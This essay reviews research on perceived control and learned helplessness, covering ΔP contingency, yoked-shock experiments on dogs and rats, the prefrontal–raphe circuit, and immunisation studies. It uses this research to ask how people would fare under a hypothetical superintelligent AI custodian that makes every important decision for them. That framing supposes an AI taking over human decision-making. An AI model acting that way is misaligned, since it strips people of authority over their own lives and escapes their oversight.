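# Perceived control, learned helplessness and wellbeing: what the experiments predict for people under an AI custodian

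## Control, perceived control and how they are measured

Perceived control is a person's belief that what happens to them depends on what they do. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, when they noticed that dogs given inescapable electric shocks later failed to escape shocks they could easily have stopped. They named this passivity learned helplessness, and later researchers linked lack of control to low mood, weak motivation and, less certainly, poor health in people. This research bears on how people would fare under an AI custodian, a superintelligent AI that keeps everyone alive, healthy, comfortable and well supplied, and also makes every decision that matters. Would people feel well and go on functioning, or would they become passive like the dogs? And if the harm comes from believing that they lack control, rather than from actually lacking it, would it be enough to let them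 think they were in charge?

No experiment has put people under an AI custodian, so the evidence has to come from smaller cases, in which psychologists have used the word "control" to mean different things. Skinner (1996), in *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, sorted more than 100 terms from the literature, starting from a division between objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. Three ideas are enough for most purposes. A person has actual control over an outcome when its probability depends on what the person does. Perceived control is the belief or feeling of having actual control, and people can overestimate or underestimate how much they have. Locus of control is a person's general, lasting belief about whether outcomes in life come from their own actions (an internal locus) or from luck and other people (an external locus).

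Fielder, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sense of control buffers against stress*, repeat an old claim in the field that actual control matters only to someone who recognises it. This is plausible for mood but too strong as a general rule. A tenant who airs the rooms out of habit, without knowing that this prevents mould, still breathes better air.

### Contingency: control as a difference between two probabilities

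Learning researchers measure actual control as a contingency, written ΔP ("delta P"):

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no action})$$

The upright bar means "given". The value ranges from +1 to −1. At +1, the outcome always follows the action and never occurs without it. At zero, the action makes no difference. At −1, the action always prevents an outcome that would otherwise occur. A negative value is also control, because the person can get the outcome by not acting.

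A computer task from Msetfi, Kornbrot and colleagues (2015), in *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning*, makes the arithmetic concrete. A blue triangle appears on the screen for one second, the participant presses the spacebar or does not, and a ping may follow. There are 40 rounds. Say the participant presses in 20 of them and holds back in the other 20. Here is a version with some control, in which 15 of the presses bring a ping and only 5 of the pauses do:

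$$\Delta P = \frac{15}{20} - \frac{5}{20} = 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.50$$

In one of the conditions that Msetfi and colleagues actually ran, the ping was just as likely after a pause as after a press:

$$\Delta P = \frac{15}{20} - \frac{15}{20} = 0.75 - 0.75 = 0$$

The participant with control hears 20 pings and the participant without control hears 30. ΔP measures whether acting affects the outcome, which is separate from how good the outcome is. A person can get everything they want, every time, with a ΔP of zero.

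People can roughly judge how likely an outcome is when they do nothing. *Investigating the sense of agency and its relation to subclinical traits* describes an experiment in which Shanks and Dickinson fixed the probability of an outcome after a button press at 0.85 for every group and varied only its probability without a press. Participants' ratings of control varied with the difference between the two probabilities (ΔP). But in the experiments reported in *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect*, participants consistently saw a positive link between events when ΔP was zero.

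The formula covers one action and one outcome, so a person lacks control over an outcome only if ΔP is zero for every action open to them. It also needs some rounds without the action, because someone who presses at every triangle never learns what happens without pressing. Outside the laboratory, hardly anyone knows the two probabilities. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* notes that to show that people think they have control when they have none, an experimenter has to know the true amount of control and be able to set it, which is almost never possible in ordinary life.

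### The yoked design

An animal that can switch off a shock will switch it off early, so an animal without control usually suffers more pain as well. Any harm that follows could therefore come from the lack of control or from the extra pain.

The yoked design varies control while keeping pain the same. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, recount how Seligman and Maier introduced it in their 1967 dog experiments. A shock starts for two dogs at the same moment. One dog can end it for both by pressing a panel, while nothing the other, yoked dog does affects it. Both dogs therefore receive the same number of shocks, of the same strength and length. A third dog gets no shocks. The design also works with rewards. One animal earns food by pressing a lever, and its partner gets a pellet at the same moments, whatever the partner is doing.

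Baratta and colleagues complain that much research on uncontrollable stress compares only shocked with unshocked animals and leaves out animals that can control the shocks. In the modern version of the experiment, pairs of rats receive identical tail shocks, which one rat in each pair can stop by turning a wheel with its front paws. Afterwards, both rats drink less sugar water and run less in their exercise wheels. Their stress hormones rise by the same amount and for the same time, and many immune responses do not depend on control either. A researcher who left out the rats with control would have attributed all these effects to helplessness instead of to the shocks themselves.

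The yoked design requires an event that an experimenter can start and stop instantly, and Baratta and colleagues concede that there is no obvious way to apply it to crowding, isolation or defeat by a rival. Losing control over one's own life seems more like these than like a tailshock, because it is slow and nobody can give a second person an identical dose. Matching the shocks also does not show whether an animal has registered its lack of control. *Inescapable Stress Changes Walking Behavior in Flies* reports that yoked flies walked more slowly and learned less well, but the experiments could not prove that all of these changes came from the flies' own experience of having no control.

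### Predictability, choice and competence

Control also lets the dog at the panel predict when the shock will stop, which the other shocked dog cannot do.

Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, trace prediction and control to separate kinds of learning. Prediction comes from classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal precedes an event. Control comes from instrumental conditioning, in which it learns that its own action brings a result. A person can have either without the other. A farmer who hears the weather forecast can predict the rain but can't do anything about it, while a traveller who orders from a menu in an unknown language determines what will arrive without knowing what it will be. Both examples are adapted from Langlois, Cramer and Mohagen (2002), in *Isolating the Effects of Control, Choice, and Prediction*,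 who also describe an earlier experiment on this distinction by Nickels, Cramer and Gural. Participants put one of two plugs into a box, and the plug set how long they would hear unpleasant noise. Some could watch a counter afterwards and some could not. For others, the experimenter picked the plug by flipping a coin. Those who picked their own plug reported more influence over the listening time, whether or not they could see the counter.

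Langlois and colleagues tried to separate the effects of choice and control. They told 63 students that they would proofread medical manuscripts for either 2 or 20 minutes, depending on the card inside one of two envelopes. One group chose between envelopes with different times, without knowing which was which. Another group also chose, but a sign told them that both envelopes held the same time. For the last group, the experimenter flipped a coin between two identical envelopes. The students whose choice made a difference felt more control and more responsibility than the other students. Those whose choice made no difference did not differ significantly from those who had no choice.

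A second experiment, with 244 students, had similar results. The differences in set-up accounted for about a quarter of the variation in felt control. Students given an empty choice felt just as helpless as students given no choice. Whether the two groups also felt the same degree of control was inconclusive, because their ratings did not differ significantly but an equivalence test did not show that they were equivalent either.

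By the formula, the students with different envelopes had complete control, since picking left instead of right changed the chance of the short task from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. But they could not use that control to get the short task, because they did not know which envelope was which and had even odds whichever they picked. Oddly, they still felt in control. Their ratings followed whether the choice affected the outcome rather than whether it improved their chances.

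The experiments leave a gap exactly where an illusion of control would fit. Students with an empty choice knew that it was empty, because the sign was in front of them. Whether an empty choice feels like control when nobody has disclosed the fact is a question that Langlois and colleagues raise and do not test. (The stakes were also tiny. Nobody had to do any proofreading in the end.)

Competence also tends to accompany control. Thompson and Schlehofer, in *Perceived Control*, a guide for health researchers from the US National Cancer Institute, divide perceived control into the belief that effective actions exist for people in general and the belief that one can carry them out oneself. They classify the first as locus of control and the second as self-efficacy. A smoker may be sure that quitting prolongs life but equally sure that he will never manage to quit. Training can help someone who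 lacks the skill, but not someone who believes, rightly or wrongly, that no skill would make a difference.

Experimenters can check whether people who say they felt in control only mean that they found the task easy. Fielder and colleagues had adults play a game in which well-timed actions stopped a spinning wheel and earned or saved small sums. The players rated their control and the difficulty every ten rounds, and their stress less often. Among 473 players in one study and 201 in another, those who felt less control reported more stress, even after the researchers adjusted for perceived difficulty and the share of rounds won. A control rating ten points lower went with a stress rating about one point higher in the first study and about three points higher in the second. These differences are modest, and this part of the work is correlational, so stress may have lowered the sense of control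 rather than the other way round.

### Rotter's scale and the general belief

A rating of a wheel or an envelope task applies only to that task. The psychologist Julian Rotter wanted to measure a belief that people carry from one situation to the next, and he published the best-known questionnaire for it in *Generalized expectancies for internal versus external control of reinforcement* (1966). EMERGE, a collection of survey measures at the University of California San Diego, reproduces the questionnaire in full. It has 29 pairs of statements, and respondents must choose one statement from each pair. Six pairs are filler to disguise the purpose. The score is the number of external statements chosen in the other 23 pairs, so it runs from 0 (fully internal) to 23 (fully external).

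In one pair, the external option is "Many of the unhappy things in people's lives are partly due to bad luck", and the internal option is that people's own mistakes are responsible. Another pair asks respondents to choose between the view that the average citizen can influence the government and the view that a few powerful people run the world. Other pairs concern exam grades, friendship, who gets to be the boss, and war.

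The scale combines a wide range of items into a single score. *Personal Relative Deprivation and Locus of Control*, a recent study that used it, reports a respectable conventional reliability of 0.79, but only 0.47 on a stricter index that estimates how much of the variation in total scores reflects one common belief. Many of the items are also about people in general, and someone can think that the world is unfair but that their own life is in good order. *Internal-External Control and Competent and Innovative Behavior Among Negro College Students* (1970) therefore separated beliefs about one's own life from beliefs about people in general. Its hypotheses were that students who believed they controlled their own lives would be more competent, and that students who blamed the system for Black Americans' disadvantages would be more innovative. Blaming the system counts as an "external" answer,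 but such an answer may be an accurate description of the society someone lives in.

Hanna Levenson's later questionnaire deals with part of this. Its items concern only the respondent's own life, and it scores chance and "powerful others" separately. *Internality and the internalisation of failure* quotes her reasoning that people who think the world has no order should behave differently from people who think it has an order and that someone else controls it. Rotter's scale can give both groups the same score. For people under an AI custodian, the powerful-others score would be the most relevant.

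People's general beliefs about control are also only loosely related to how much control they feel at a given moment. In the wheel game, players with a more internal locus of control gave significantly higher control ratings in one of the two studies but not in the other. Langlois and colleagues gave Rotter's scale to the students in their second experiment and found no significant correlation with any of the ratings. Most of the large health studies measure general beliefs, so their results do not necessarily apply to how someone feels when they lose control of a particular decision.

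### Mood, life satisfaction, motivation and health

"Would people be well?" also combines several questions. Mood is how someone feels now or has felt lately, and researchers measure it with an on-screen slider or a symptom list such as the Beck Depression Inventory, whose 21 items add up to a score between 0 and 63. Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of their life as a whole. It can differ from mood, because someone can have pleasant days and still consider their life wasted. Motivation shows in behaviour, such as whether an animal tries to escape or how long a person keeps working on a problem. Health measures range from stress hormones to the date of death.

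Learned helplessness comprises several deficits that need not occur together. *Do positive childhood and adult experiences counter the effects of adverse childhood* lists deficits in motivation, in recognising that one's behaviour affects outcomes, and in emotional wellbeing. The rats that could stop their shocks went on to learn and escape normally, but like their yoked partners they lost interest in sugar water, which many researchers treat as a sign of lost pleasure. In the first envelope experiment, the students with real control felt more in control but no less helpless.

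People also distinguish between controlling events and controlling their own feelings about them. Bryant's *A Four-Factor Model of Perceived Control* found that people make separate judgements of how well they can avoid bad outcomes, cope with them, obtain good outcomes and savour them. Beliefs about avoiding and obtaining correlated at 0.50, while beliefs about coping and savouring correlated at only 0.27. Someone could therefore lose all influence over what happens and still feel able to enjoy good outcomes.

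A higher rating of one's own control also does not always indicate better health. In the online studies by Msetfi and colleagues, high perceived control was associated with more euphoric symptoms of bipolar disorder, and individualist values such as self-reliance and personal success accounted for all of this association. The relation between low perceived control and depression varied with how strongly people held collectivist values, which put the group's goals and ties before the individual's.

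## Dogs and rats given shocks they could not stop

Psychologists discovered learned helplessness by accident. In the mid-1960s, Bruce Overmier and Russell Leaf, graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania, were testing a theory of how animals learn to avoid danger. They taught dogs to fear a signal by pairing it with electric shocks, then tried to train the same dogs to escape shocks in a different apparatus. Untreated dogs learn this quickly, but these dogs often failed. Maier, Peterson and Schwartz (2000), in *From Helplessness to Hope*, recount that researchers in the laboratory regarded the failure as a nuisance, reversed the order of the two stages and went on testing their theory. Martin Seligman, another student there, and Steven Maier, from the laboratory next door, thought the failure might be more interesting than the theory.

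### The harness and the shuttle box

Overmier and Seligman (1967), in *Effects of Inescapable Shock upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, dropped the signal and gave dogs only the shocks. They strapped each dog into a cloth hammock with its legs hanging through four holes, and taped electrodes to its hind feet. Eight dogs each received 64 five-second shocks, about 90 seconds apart, which they could not avoid or stop. Two more groups of eight received shorter shocks, and a fourth group of eight received none.

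The next day, each dog had ten trials in a shuttle box, which has two compartments separated by a barrier about as high as the dog's shoulder. In each trial, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. Jumping the barrier within those ten seconds prevented the shock, and jumping later ended it. If the dog did not jump, the trial ended after a minute.

One of the eight unshocked dogs never escaped. In the three groups that had received shocks in the harness, five, four and three of the eight dogs never escaped. These dogs barked and ran about at the first shock, as any dog would, but soon fell silent and stayed where they were until it stopped. Some jumped the barrier once and then went back to taking the shocks, whereas an unshocked dog that had escaped once usually escaped faster the next time. Some of the previously shocked dogs hopped over the barrier between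 trials, or at the end of the session to get out of the box, so they were physically able to jump.

All the shocked dogs had lacked control, so the shocks alone might have made them passive. Seligman and Maier (1967) tested this with the yoked design in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*. Eight dogs learned to stop each shock with a single press of a panel beside their heads. Eight yoked dogs typically gave up pressing their panels after about 30 shocks, and eight others received no shocks in the harness. The next day all 24 dogs had ten trials in the shuttle box.

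| Treatment in the harness | Dogs that failed at least 9 of 10 trials | Average failures out of 10 | Average time to jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks the dog could stop | 0 of 8 | 2.63 | 27 seconds |
| No shocks | 1 of 8 | 2.25 | 26 seconds |
| Yoked shocks | 6 of 8 | 7.25 | 48 seconds |

The groups are small, but the difference is hard to explain by chance. If control had no effect, a random division of the 16 shocked dogs would put all six failures in the yoked group only about once in 286 times.

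Seligman and Maier dropped two dogs from the group with control because the dogs never learned to press the panel, which might have left only the quick learners. But one of the two later escaped normally in the shuttle box, and the other was too ill to be tested. Even counting both as failures, two of the ten dogs with control would have failed, compared with six of the eight without it.

The shocks were also matched more loosely than in the one-to-one pairing that Baratta and colleagues recount. In the 1967 paper, every yoked dog received the same series of shocks, each lasting as long as the average for the group with control. The slower dogs in that group must therefore have received more shock than the yoked dogs, yet none of the slower dogs became helpless.

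Inescapable shock does not make every animal helpless. Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, reviewed results from about 150 dogs that had received inescapable shocks between 1965 and 1969. Two thirds became helpless, and the rest escaped as efficiently as untreated dogs, with no intermediate cases. About one in 20 untreated dogs also failed to learn to escape. Maier and Seligman suspected that the dogs' experiences before they reached the laboratory explained the difference. Rodents vary too, and according to *Animal models of major depression*, some become helpless after inescapable shock while others are resilient.

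It is less clear how long the effect lasts. When Overmier and Seligman waited 24 hours before testing dogs in the shuttle box, four of eight never escaped. When they waited two, three or six days, only one of eight in each group never escaped. But five of the six yoked dogs that Seligman and Maier found helpless still failed every trial a week later. These dogs had already failed in the shuttle box once, and Seligman and Maier thought returning to it might have brought back a temporary emotional state. Seligman and Groves later found, in *Nontransient learned helplessness* (1970), that several spaced sessions of inescapable shock left dogs helpless a week afterwards, while a single session did not.

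### The original theory

Seligman and Maier explained the yoked dogs' behaviour as the result of something they had learned. With the additions they made over the next few years, the explanation runs as follows:

1. Shock at first makes a dog struggle, whether or not struggling helps.
2. The yoked dog learns that the shock is just as likely to stop when it presses, pulls or barks as when it does nothing. For every action open to it, ΔP is zero.
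3. It expects this to remain true, and the shock in the shuttle box is similar enough for the expectation to carry over.
4. A dog tries to escape partly because it expects trying to bring relief. Without that expectation, it tries less.
5. If it does jump and the shock stops, what it learned in the harness makes it harder to learn that the jump worked.

The fifth step explains why some dogs jumped once and then stopped. By 1976, Maier and Seligman had added emotional effects such as anxiety and low mood.

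The theory was controversial because most learning researchers at the time were behaviourists, who explained learning by what happens immediately after a response. If relief follows a movement, the animal makes that movement more often. But to learn that it lacks control, an animal must also keep track of what happens when it does nothing. Maier and Seligman claimed that a dog compares how likely relief is when it responds and when it does not, and forms an expectation. Many of their colleagues thought this was an unnecessary appeal to the animal's mind.

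### Rival explanations

Overmier and Seligman tested whether the dogs failed to escape because they had become used to shocks. They raised the current in the shuttle box from 4.5 to 6.5 milliamperes, and the preshocked dogs still failed on 54 of 80 trials, compared with 68 of 80 at the lower current. The difference was not statistically significant. The yoked experiment is better evidence against this explanation, because the dogs that could stop the shocks had the same opportunity to get used to them and still escaped normally.

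A more persistent rival explanation was learned inactivity. Holding still, or tensing in a certain way, might have made the shocks in the harness slightly less painful. The dog would then have learned to hold still and would do the same in the shuttle box, which would explain its behaviour without any appeal to expectations. To rule this out, Overmier and Seligman paralysed dogs with curare, a drug that blocks the muscles, so that no movement could ease the pain, and kept them breathing artificially during the shocks. Three of these eight dogs never escaped the next day, while all eight dogs that had been paralysed without shocks escaped at least once. Seligman and Maier conceded that some process in the nervous system that didn't involve the muscles might still have rewarded inactivity.

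Inactivity was also hard to separate from helplessness because the escape tasks all required movement. A dog that stayed put might have learned to stay put, stopped trying, or been unable to move properly. The third possibility came from Jay Weiss and others, who found that inescapable shock depletes norepinephrine, a chemical messenger in the brain that they thought animals need to move. Depletion would also explain why most dogs recovered in two days, since the brain could replenish its supply in that time.

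Two experiments dealt with this by changing the task. According to Maier and colleagues, Jackson, Alexander and Maier (1980) used a task in which learning did not depend on how much the animal moved, and Minor, Jackson and Maier (1984) used one in which the animal had to hold back a movement in order to escape. Animals previously given uncontrollable shock did badly in the 1984 task because they kept moving. Neither a habit of stillness nor a shortage of norepinephrine would produce that mistake. But the animals often did move less as well, so the rival explanations were incomplete but partly right about what happens to the animals.

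In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) repeatedly forced helpless dogs to make the movement that ended the shock, and the dogs recovered. On the original theory, they recovered because they learned that jumping worked. Learned inactivity could also explain the recovery, if the forced movements replaced one habit with another. In *Effects of inescapable shock in the rat*, Burdette and colleagues tried a similar treatment on rats, training them to run down an alley after the inescapable shocks and before the escape test. The treatment worked, which favoured competing habits, but the behaviour of one control group left other explanations open.

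For years, researchers could barely produce helplessness in rats. Maier and Seligman explained in their 1976 review that the test has to require something a rat does not do readily. After inescapable shock, a rat would still press a lever once to end a shock, or run to the other side of a box. It failed if it had to press three times or run across and back, or if the shock stopped three seconds after the rat crossed instead of at once. The dogs' collapse was therefore an extreme case, and the rats' trouble was closer to a failure to persist or to notice what had worked.

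Uncontrollable shock improved some kinds of learning in rats. Maier and colleagues describe experiments from 1988 in which it shifted the animals' attention from their own movements to signals in their surroundings. The shocked rats learned better than normal rats on tasks that required close attention to such signals.

### The reversal

The original theory never explained why the effect usually wore off in two or three days. An animal that has learned a fact should not forget it so quickly. The theory dealt only with trying and learning, but animals given uncontrollable shocks also fought less, ate and drank less, and became more sensitive to morphine.

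Another, simpler problem took decades to receive proper attention. The 1967 result is a difference between two groups of shocked dogs, and the figures in the table fit two explanations of it. Seligman and Maier assumed that the yoked dogs had learned something harmful and that the dogs with control had merely been spared. Prolonged shock might instead make any dog passive unless something prevents it, in which case the dogs with control were the ones that had learned something.

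In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, Maier and Seligman (2016) reversed their original theory. They argued that passivity is an unlearned response to prolonged aversive events, and that learning they have control stops animals from becoming passive.

The new theory involves two parts of the brain. The dorsal raphe nucleus is a cluster of cells in the brainstem that sends serotonin, another chemical messenger, to many other regions. Shock excites these cells, and their serotonin acts on the amygdala to increase fear and on the periaqueductal grey to suppress escape movements. The medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, can restrain the raphe by exciting small inhibitory cells inside it. According to the theory, it does this only when the animal has control.

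### The evidence from rats

Most of the evidence comes from Maier's laboratory, which used the pairs of rats with wheels and tailshocks. Serotonin cells in the raphe respond much more strongly in yoked rats than in rats that can stop the shocks. *The role of the dorsal raphé nucleus in reward-seeking behavior* cites studies that found this difference both by using a marker of cell activity and by measuring serotonin directly. The yoked rats' cells then stay oversensitive. According to Baratta and colleagues, five minutes with a young rat is enough to set off a large release of serotonin in a rat that has recently had inescapable shocks.

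Destroying the raphe prevented the later passivity and fear, and so did suppressing its serotonin cells, either during the shocks or only during the later test. Activating these cells with a drug, without any shock, produced the same behaviour as inescapable shock. This last result is hard to explain with the original theory, because rats that received no shocks could not have learned that they were unable to stop them.

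Changes in the raphe may also explain how long the behavioural effects last. Its serotonin cells carry receptors that normally reduce the cells' activity when serotonin builds up. Prolonged high levels make these receptors less responsive for a few days, about as long as the effects last. This does not obviously explain the dogs that Seligman and Groves found helpless after a week, although repeated sessions may have affected the brain for longer than one session would.

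The raphe is too small to detect whether turning a wheel ends a shock, and it lacks the sensory and motor inputs to do so. The regions that excite it do so equally in rats with control and in yoked rats, so Baratta and colleagues looked for a region that inhibits it. They injected a tracer to label the prefrontal cells that connect to the raphe, and found that these cells were more active in the rats with control.

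The decisive experiments separated having control from the prefrontal cortex's response to it. In one, the researchers used a drug, which *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* identifies as muscimol, to temporarily silence the prefrontal cortex during the shocks. Rats with control still learned to turn the wheel as fast as normal rats and ended every shock themselves. But their raphe cells responded as strongly as those of yoked rats, and they later froze more and escaped badly. Silencing the same region in yoked or unshocked rats had no effect.

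In the opposite experiment, the researchers used a drug to activate the prefrontal cortex while rats received shocks they could not stop. These rats later escaped as well as rats that had been able to stop the shocks.

The silencing experiment counts heavily against the original theory. If helplessness came from learning that ΔP is zero, rats that successfully turned a wheel should not have become helpless. And if yoked rats needed the prefrontal cortex to learn that they lacked control, silencing it should have protected them. The original theory could be right if animals use another part of the brain to learn that they lack control, but it would still have to explain why the successful rats became helpless. The new theory also has a problem, because passivity cannot explain why some animals in the 1984 study failed by moving too much. The explanation may lie in the dorsal striatum, a region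 involved in learning escape responses, which also receives serotonin from the raphe.

Another experiment shows that control does more than protect an animal from the effects of shock. Groups of rats competed for one warm spot on a cold cage floor. Rats that had been able to stop shocks a week earlier held the spot longer and pushed rivals away more often than yoked or unshocked rats. Yoked and unshocked rats held it for similar lengths of time. Silencing part of the prefrontal cortex during the original shocks removed the advantage.

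Control protects a rat only if the rat learns that turning the wheel ends the shock. This goal-directed learning depends on a different part of the striatum from the one that lets a rat turn the wheel out of habit. When researchers blocked learning in the goal-directed part, rats still ended the shocks but were no longer protected. Blocking learning in the habit part made no difference.

These are the most informative animal experiments available on the difference between actual and perceived control. The rats with a silenced prefrontal cortex had almost complete control over how long each shock lasted, but gained nothing from it beyond shorter shocks. The rats with an activated prefrontal cortex were protected even though they had no control. Baratta and colleagues conclude that protection depends on the brain's response rather than on whether the animal objectively has control. The experiments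 don't show that a false belief in control would protect a rat, because the researchers gave the rats a drug and nothing in the rats' behaviour shows that they thought their wheels worked.

### Females, shocks and human brains

Until recently, almost all of these experiments used male rats. When the laboratory tested females, control did not protect them. Females that could stop the shocks later showed as much fear, avoided other rats as much and escaped as badly as their yoked partners, even though they had turned the wheel as efficiently as males. (The 1967 papers do not give separate results for male and female dogs.)

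Control did not protect the females, apparently because they learned to turn the wheel by habit. During the shocks, dopamine in their prefrontal cortex rose and stayed high, whereas in males it soon fell back. When researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor there, the females switched to goal-directed learning, and control protected them too. So the protective mechanism exists in both sexes, but this task did not engage it in females. The relation between turning the wheel and relief may encourage habits, and Baratta and colleagues suggest trying a task with a closer link between effort and result. Until someone does, the evidence that control protects against stress is strong only for male rats in the wheel-turning task.

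It also holds only for some of the effects of shock. The circuit should make control matter only for behaviour that the prefrontal cortex regulates, and the findings fit this prediction. Earlier control reduces the fear that rats learn to associate with shocks, but not their freezing at the smell of a predator.

Shocks are convenient because a rat learns to stop them within minutes, but using them restricts the theory as well as the data. The revised theory is about aversive events and gives no reason to expect passivity in an animal that nothing unpleasant has happened to. The original theory did give one, because an animal could learn from any outcome that ΔP is zero. Maier and Seligman had predicted that food arriving regardless of what an animal did would also make it slower to learn to work for food.

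The evidence in humans is much thinner. *Anticipating control over aversive stimuli is mediated by the medial prefrontal cortex*, a brain-imaging study of healthy adults, links the same general region to expecting control over something unpleasant. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso cite further human work in which the region responded differently when a threat was controllable. These findings agree with the rat circuit, but scans can only show that activity in a region accompanies a sense of control, whereas in rats researchers switched the region on and off. Brain stimulation in people would be hard to aim, because researchers are not sure which part of the human prefrontal cortex corresponds to the part they silenced in rats, and perhaps only one in 20 of the output cells there connects to the raphe.

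Both recent reviews still draw practical conclusions. Baratta and colleagues argue that therapy and prevention should teach people to analyse what their actions achieve instead of drilling them in good habits, though they admit that the step from rats to therapy is speculative. Two of the three invented the original theory, so their rejection of it is more persuasive, but they are not independent judges of its replacement. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso propose teaching "learned controllability", for example through virtual-reality exercises where actions have obvious effects. They chose their literature to support that hypothesis instead of searching systematically, and they describe helplessness as something animals learn even though they cite the 2016 paper that withdrew the claim.

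## Whether earlier success protects against later helplessness

In a second experiment in the 1967 paper that introduced the yoked dogs, Seligman and Maier tested whether having had control helps an animal later, when it has none. They gave dogs ten escape trials in the shuttle box, then inescapable shocks in the harness. When put back in the box, the dogs escaped normally. Seligman and Maier called this protection immunisation.

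In their 1976 review, Maier and Seligman gave two explanations for why earlier success protected the dogs. A dog that has learned that its actions stop shocks should find it harder to learn that they don't. It might also learn that shocks are escapable in the box and inescapable in the harness. The second explanation makes the result less impressive, because the final test used the same box and the same jump as the training, so the dogs may have remembered the way out.

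Later work with rats largely removes this doubt. Baratta and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats turned a wheel to stop tailshocks and, a week later, lost a fight with another rat. The shocks and the fight took place on different floors, with different experimenters, so that little about the fight would remind the rats of the shocks. Defeat normally releases a large amount of serotonin and leaves rats bad at escaping, much as inescapable shock does. Having controlled the shocks earlier prevented both effects.

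Earlier success can protect an animal even when experimenters taught it how to succeed. *Learned helplessness in the rat* (Seligman and Beagley, 1975) describes an escape task that required rats to jump up, which untrained rats failed to do. The experimenters put some rats through the movement until the rats learned it, and these rats did not become passive.

Earlier control also makes animals try harder when their efforts have no effect. In the harness, the trained dogs pressed their disconnected panels more than dogs that had never received shocks. Volpicelli and colleagues (1983) found similar persistence in rats and called it "learned mastery", although the rats had no control at the time.

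### Early experience

Hannum and colleagues (1976) gave two groups of rats four sessions of shock shortly after weaning. Only one group could stop the shocks, and a third group received none. At 90 days old, the rats that had lacked control failed to learn to press a lever three times to end a shock, while the other two groups learned it well. This shows that early lack of control did lasting harm. Hannum and colleagues also reported that early control gave lasting protection. Protection also lasted in a more recent experiment cited by Baratta and colleagues, in which rats that could stop shocks at 35 days old, in adolescence, resisted the effects of inescapable shock 56 days later.

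The evidence from dogs is similar but weaker. In unpublished work, Maier and Seligman found that dogs given inescapable shocks as puppies later lost contests for a cup of dog food against dogs that had received escapable shocks or none. Seligman and Groves raised dogs in laboratory cages, where they had little chance to control anything, and small amounts of inescapable shock were enough to make these dogs lastingly helpless. This fits the suspicion that a dog's earlier life explains why a third of dogs never became helpless. But a dog raised in a cage misses much besides control, including ordinary company and exercise.

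### What the protection depends on

Amat and colleagues (2006) showed that silencing the prefrontal cortex in rats prevented immunisation, whether they did so while the rats had control or during the later inescapable shocks. In another experiment, they blocked the production of new proteins in this region after the rats had stopped the shocks. Control still spared these rats the immediate effects of the shocks but no longer protected them in future, so immunisation seems to require a lasting physical change in the brain. Inescapable shock then activates the cells that restrain the raphe, which it does not normally do.

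According to Baratta and colleagues, activating the prefrontal cortex immunised rats only if they were receiving shocks at the time. They infer that someone who has had only good experiences may be impossible to immunise against adversity. They also report that control did not immunise female rats in the wheel task. A drug can sometimes replace earlier experience. A single dose of the anaesthetic ketamine, which activates the same pathway, protected rats against inescapable shock a month later.

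Immunisation may not require anything unpleasant. Mullins and Winefield (1977), in *Immunization and helplessness phenomena in the rat in a nonaversive situation*, gave rats an insoluble problem without shocks. The rats then did worse at learning to tell visual signals apart, but the harm was significantly smaller if they had solved a problem beforehand. Maier and Seligman also quote a much older observation by Masserman (1943), who frightened monkeys while they were eating, which left them disturbed almost indefinitely. Monkeys that had learned to work the signals and the feeder themselves did better, and gradually started to try the switches again as they grew hungrier.

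The two results suggest that control over ordinary good things, such as food, can make an animal more willing to try again. Neither refutes Baratta and colleagues, because Masserman did not set out to isolate control, and failing at a visual task may have little to do with the brain's response to shock.

### Mixed success in people

Psychologists began trying to immunise people against helplessness in the 1970s, usually by giving students tasks they could succeed at before tasks they could not. Jones, Nation and Massad (1977), in *Immunization Against Learned Helplessness in Man*, compared students who had succeeded at the earlier tasks every time, half the time or never. Those who had succeeded half the time resisted the later failures better than those who had always succeeded.

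Pigeons show a similar effect. A pigeon that has received food for every peck stops pecking soon after the food stops, while one that has received food only occasionally goes on for much longer. The second pigeon is slower to notice the change because it has often gone without food and then received it. Students with a mixed record might likewise persist because they have learned that a run of failures ends.

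If this explanation is correct, having recovered from failure, rather than having a high opinion of their own control, protects people from helplessness. Someone who had always gotten what they wanted might then be badly prepared for the first time they did not. The explanation also implies that someone who persists because their failures have always ended should eventually give up if failures stop ending.

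### Stopping a wheel before giving a speech

The best recent test in people is by Fielder and colleagues, who recruited 768 adults in the UK online. Some versions of their wheel-stopping game have a faster wheel, a smaller segment to line up with the target or slower braking, and the hardest requires players to press the brake key repeatedly. The researchers varied how difficult control was and how much control players felt they had, but pressing the key affected the wheel in every version, so ΔP was never zero.

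In the first study, participants faced a stressful task and then played an easier or harder version of the game, so it could not show whether control protects against later stress. The second study, with 295 people, put the game first. The researchers warned everyone that they would have to prepare a task on video, which kept them slightly on edge. Then 201 people played an easy version that kept getting easier, while 94 watched landscape videos, which they rated as pleasant and calming.

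The stressor came next. In half the conditions, participants had ten minutes to prepare a speech about why they deserved their ideal job, and were told that judges would score and rank it. In the others, they spent ten minutes memorising a bread recipe for a quiz. The researchers then announced that nobody had to give the speech or take the quiz. Participants rated their stress on a slider from 0 to 100 at each stage.

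| Change in stress rating | After the wheel game | After the videos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the speech or recipe task | +12.8 | +20.6 | 7.8 |
| After hearing it was cancelled | −20.0 | −13.9 | 6.1 |

Both differences are statistically significant and are about 0.3 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call small. The first is also imprecise, since its standard error of 3.1 points makes anything from about 2 to 14 points plausible. It stayed significant in one of the researchers' more complicated checks, but the second difference did not.

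The comparison with relaxing videos doesn't isolate the effect of control, though it is demanding in one respect, because the videos were also supposed to reduce stress. The players were also active, concentrating and winning, and any of these might have prepared them for a test better than looking at scenery. The study had no group that won just as often regardless of what they did, so it can't separate the effect of control from that of success. Fielder and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match rewards between conditions and cannot tell whether actual or perceived control was responsible. They also ran the conditions one after another, so different kinds of people may have signed up for each.

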